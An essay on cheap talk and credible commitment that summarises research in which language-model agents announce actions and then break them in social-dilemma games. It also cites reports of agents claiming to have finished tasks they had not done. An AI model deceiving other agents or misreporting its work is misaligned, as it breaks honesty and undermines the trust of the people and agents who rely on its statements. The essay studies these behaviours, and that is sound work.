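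Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect how well anyone does. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and their interests partly conflict. Suppose a player needs an amount of help between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Her ally wants to send exactly what she needs, but she wants 0.1 more, and each of them loses the square of the gap between the amount sent and the amount they prefer.

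If her ally believed exact figures, she would ask for 0.1 more than she needs, so he can't rely on them. At most, she can credibly tell him whether she needs "a little", meaning less than 0.3, or "a lot". Her ally responds with the average need in each case, 0.15 or 0.65. If she needs exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so either message suits her equally. She does best to say "a little" if she needs less than that and "a lot" if she needs more. If she wanted at least 0.25 more than she needed, nothing she said could inform him. With no conflict of interest, she could report the exact amount.

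In this model, the speaker reports a hidden fact. Whether a listener can rely on a promise also depends on whether the speaker will still want to keep it once the listener believes her. Two people who want to meet can trust each other's announcements about where they are going, because neither gains by going somewhere else.

In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, a diner who promises to order a cheap dish has a selfish reason to break the promise, even if everyone else keeps theirs. Five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment but only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill, because the extra 6 is split five ways. The diner therefore gains 3.8 points by switching, whatever the others order. Yet each diner earns 3 points if everyone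 orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

### Promises by language models

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on this game and five others. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the choice differed from its announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

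Some of these broken promises would have helped the other players. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. If two of three players have announced that they will go, either can make both of them better off by staying home. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it broke the promise 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would harm the group.

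The models had not chosen their announcements, and some may have ignored them. If the scenarios covered every announcement equally, a model that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7%, which was GPT-5-mini's rate in groups of three, four and five players. Most of the models also explained their choices without showing awareness that they were breaking a promise. For some models, the announcement may have had as little influence as an instruction has on a robot that carries on with its old task.

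In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three newer models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. The table shows the games in which each model broke the fewest and the most announcements when playing with copies of itself.

| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
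|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, a project that pays according to the lowest effort | 96.7%, the diner's dilemma |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, the same project | 61.9%, a group that needs one volunteer to bear a cost |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, a lake that everyone can overfish | 98.6%, the crowded bar |

In the games where models broke the most announcements, over 90% of the breaks by GPT-5.2 and Llama already appeared in the private plan. But the plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The prompts also contained separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, along with an instruction to maximise its outcome. Together these may have suggested that its actions and announcements could differ.

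Agents could break most of their announcements without exploiting each other. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama group nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and each player earned 2.99 points per round. Anyone who knew this habit could have predicted the orders, but the announcements hardly varied, so they added almost nothing to that prediction.

When GPT-5.2 and Claude played the same game together, about 90% of their first announcements were false, because they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully, changing their words to match their orders, as Anscombe's detective would. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 points each.

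Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. A single copy of Llama playing with four copies of Claude earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude copies earned 2.62. When Llama announced last, after reading the others' messages, its earnings fell to −0.10. Like the model that still expects support 75% of the time, Llama seems to have relied on the other players to do what they said, and these players did not.

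Agents can also fail to do what they said they would when they have nothing to gain from it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a game in which both players chose the option that meant defection and Claude called this cooperation. In other exchanges, Gemini announced that it would cooperate and did, while Claude proposed cooperation and then defected against a partner who cooperated. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

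*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent cannot keep, such as when an assistant with no memory between conversations promises to remember something. It also cites work from the same year in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then broke it, or claimed to have finished tasks they had not done. An estimate of what the agent can do, like SayCan's, could prevent some empty promises but would not stop an agent from lying when it would gain by it.

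### Does aligning values require language?

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that people and AI systems can't reliably align their values in complex situations without linguistic communication. He treats this as a delegation problem, in which a person (the principal) appoints an agent to act on their behalf.

LaCroix argues that conflicting values alone need not cause trouble, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants. Shared values alone don't prevent trouble either. If a principal picks a number and both players win when the agent guesses it, they want the same thing but will usually lose unless the principal can tell the agent the number. LaCroix concludes that the underlying problem is missing information. More complex information requires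 a more flexible means of conveying it, and he considers language uniquely flexible because people can combine words into indefinitely many precise messages.

He adds that watching behaviour is a poor substitute, because many different goals can explain the same actions. For example, one agent always runs to the right-hand end of a video game, whether or not the coin is there. When the coin is there, the agent behaves like one that wants the coin. A truthful statement of its goal would have told the two apart without anyone having to move the coin.

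The games show a difficulty in the rest of the argument, because language can supply missing information only if the speaker has reason to tell the truth and the listener has reason to believe it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a conflict of interest limits what the speaker can credibly convey, so conflicting values can themselves keep information hidden. LaCroix separates the problem of conflicting values from that of missing information by assuming that the principal already has the information, but an agent with conflicting values may be the only one who could provide it.

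LaCroix claims that language is necessary for aligning values, not that it is sufficient, so none of this refutes him. A refutation would have to show robust alignment in a complex setting without language. He also doubts that today's language models communicate in the required sense, since he regards their outputs as meaningless without a human interpreter. Cicero's messages are a partial counterexample, because its planned moves shaped what it wrote and other players could use the messages to predict its orders. LaCroix allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to solve some problems of missing information.

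By the fourth round, GPT-5.2 and Claude no longer misled each other about their orders, but they still had no enforceable contract. If the diners agreed that anyone who ordered the expensive dish would pay a fine of 4 points, the 3.8-point gain from ordering it would become a loss of 0.2, and a promise to order the cheap dish would be credible. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* similarly gives Diplomacy agents a protocol for negotiating joint plans as binding contracts. The diners could state the terms of such an agreement in words, but somebody would also have to check what each diner ordered and collect the fine.
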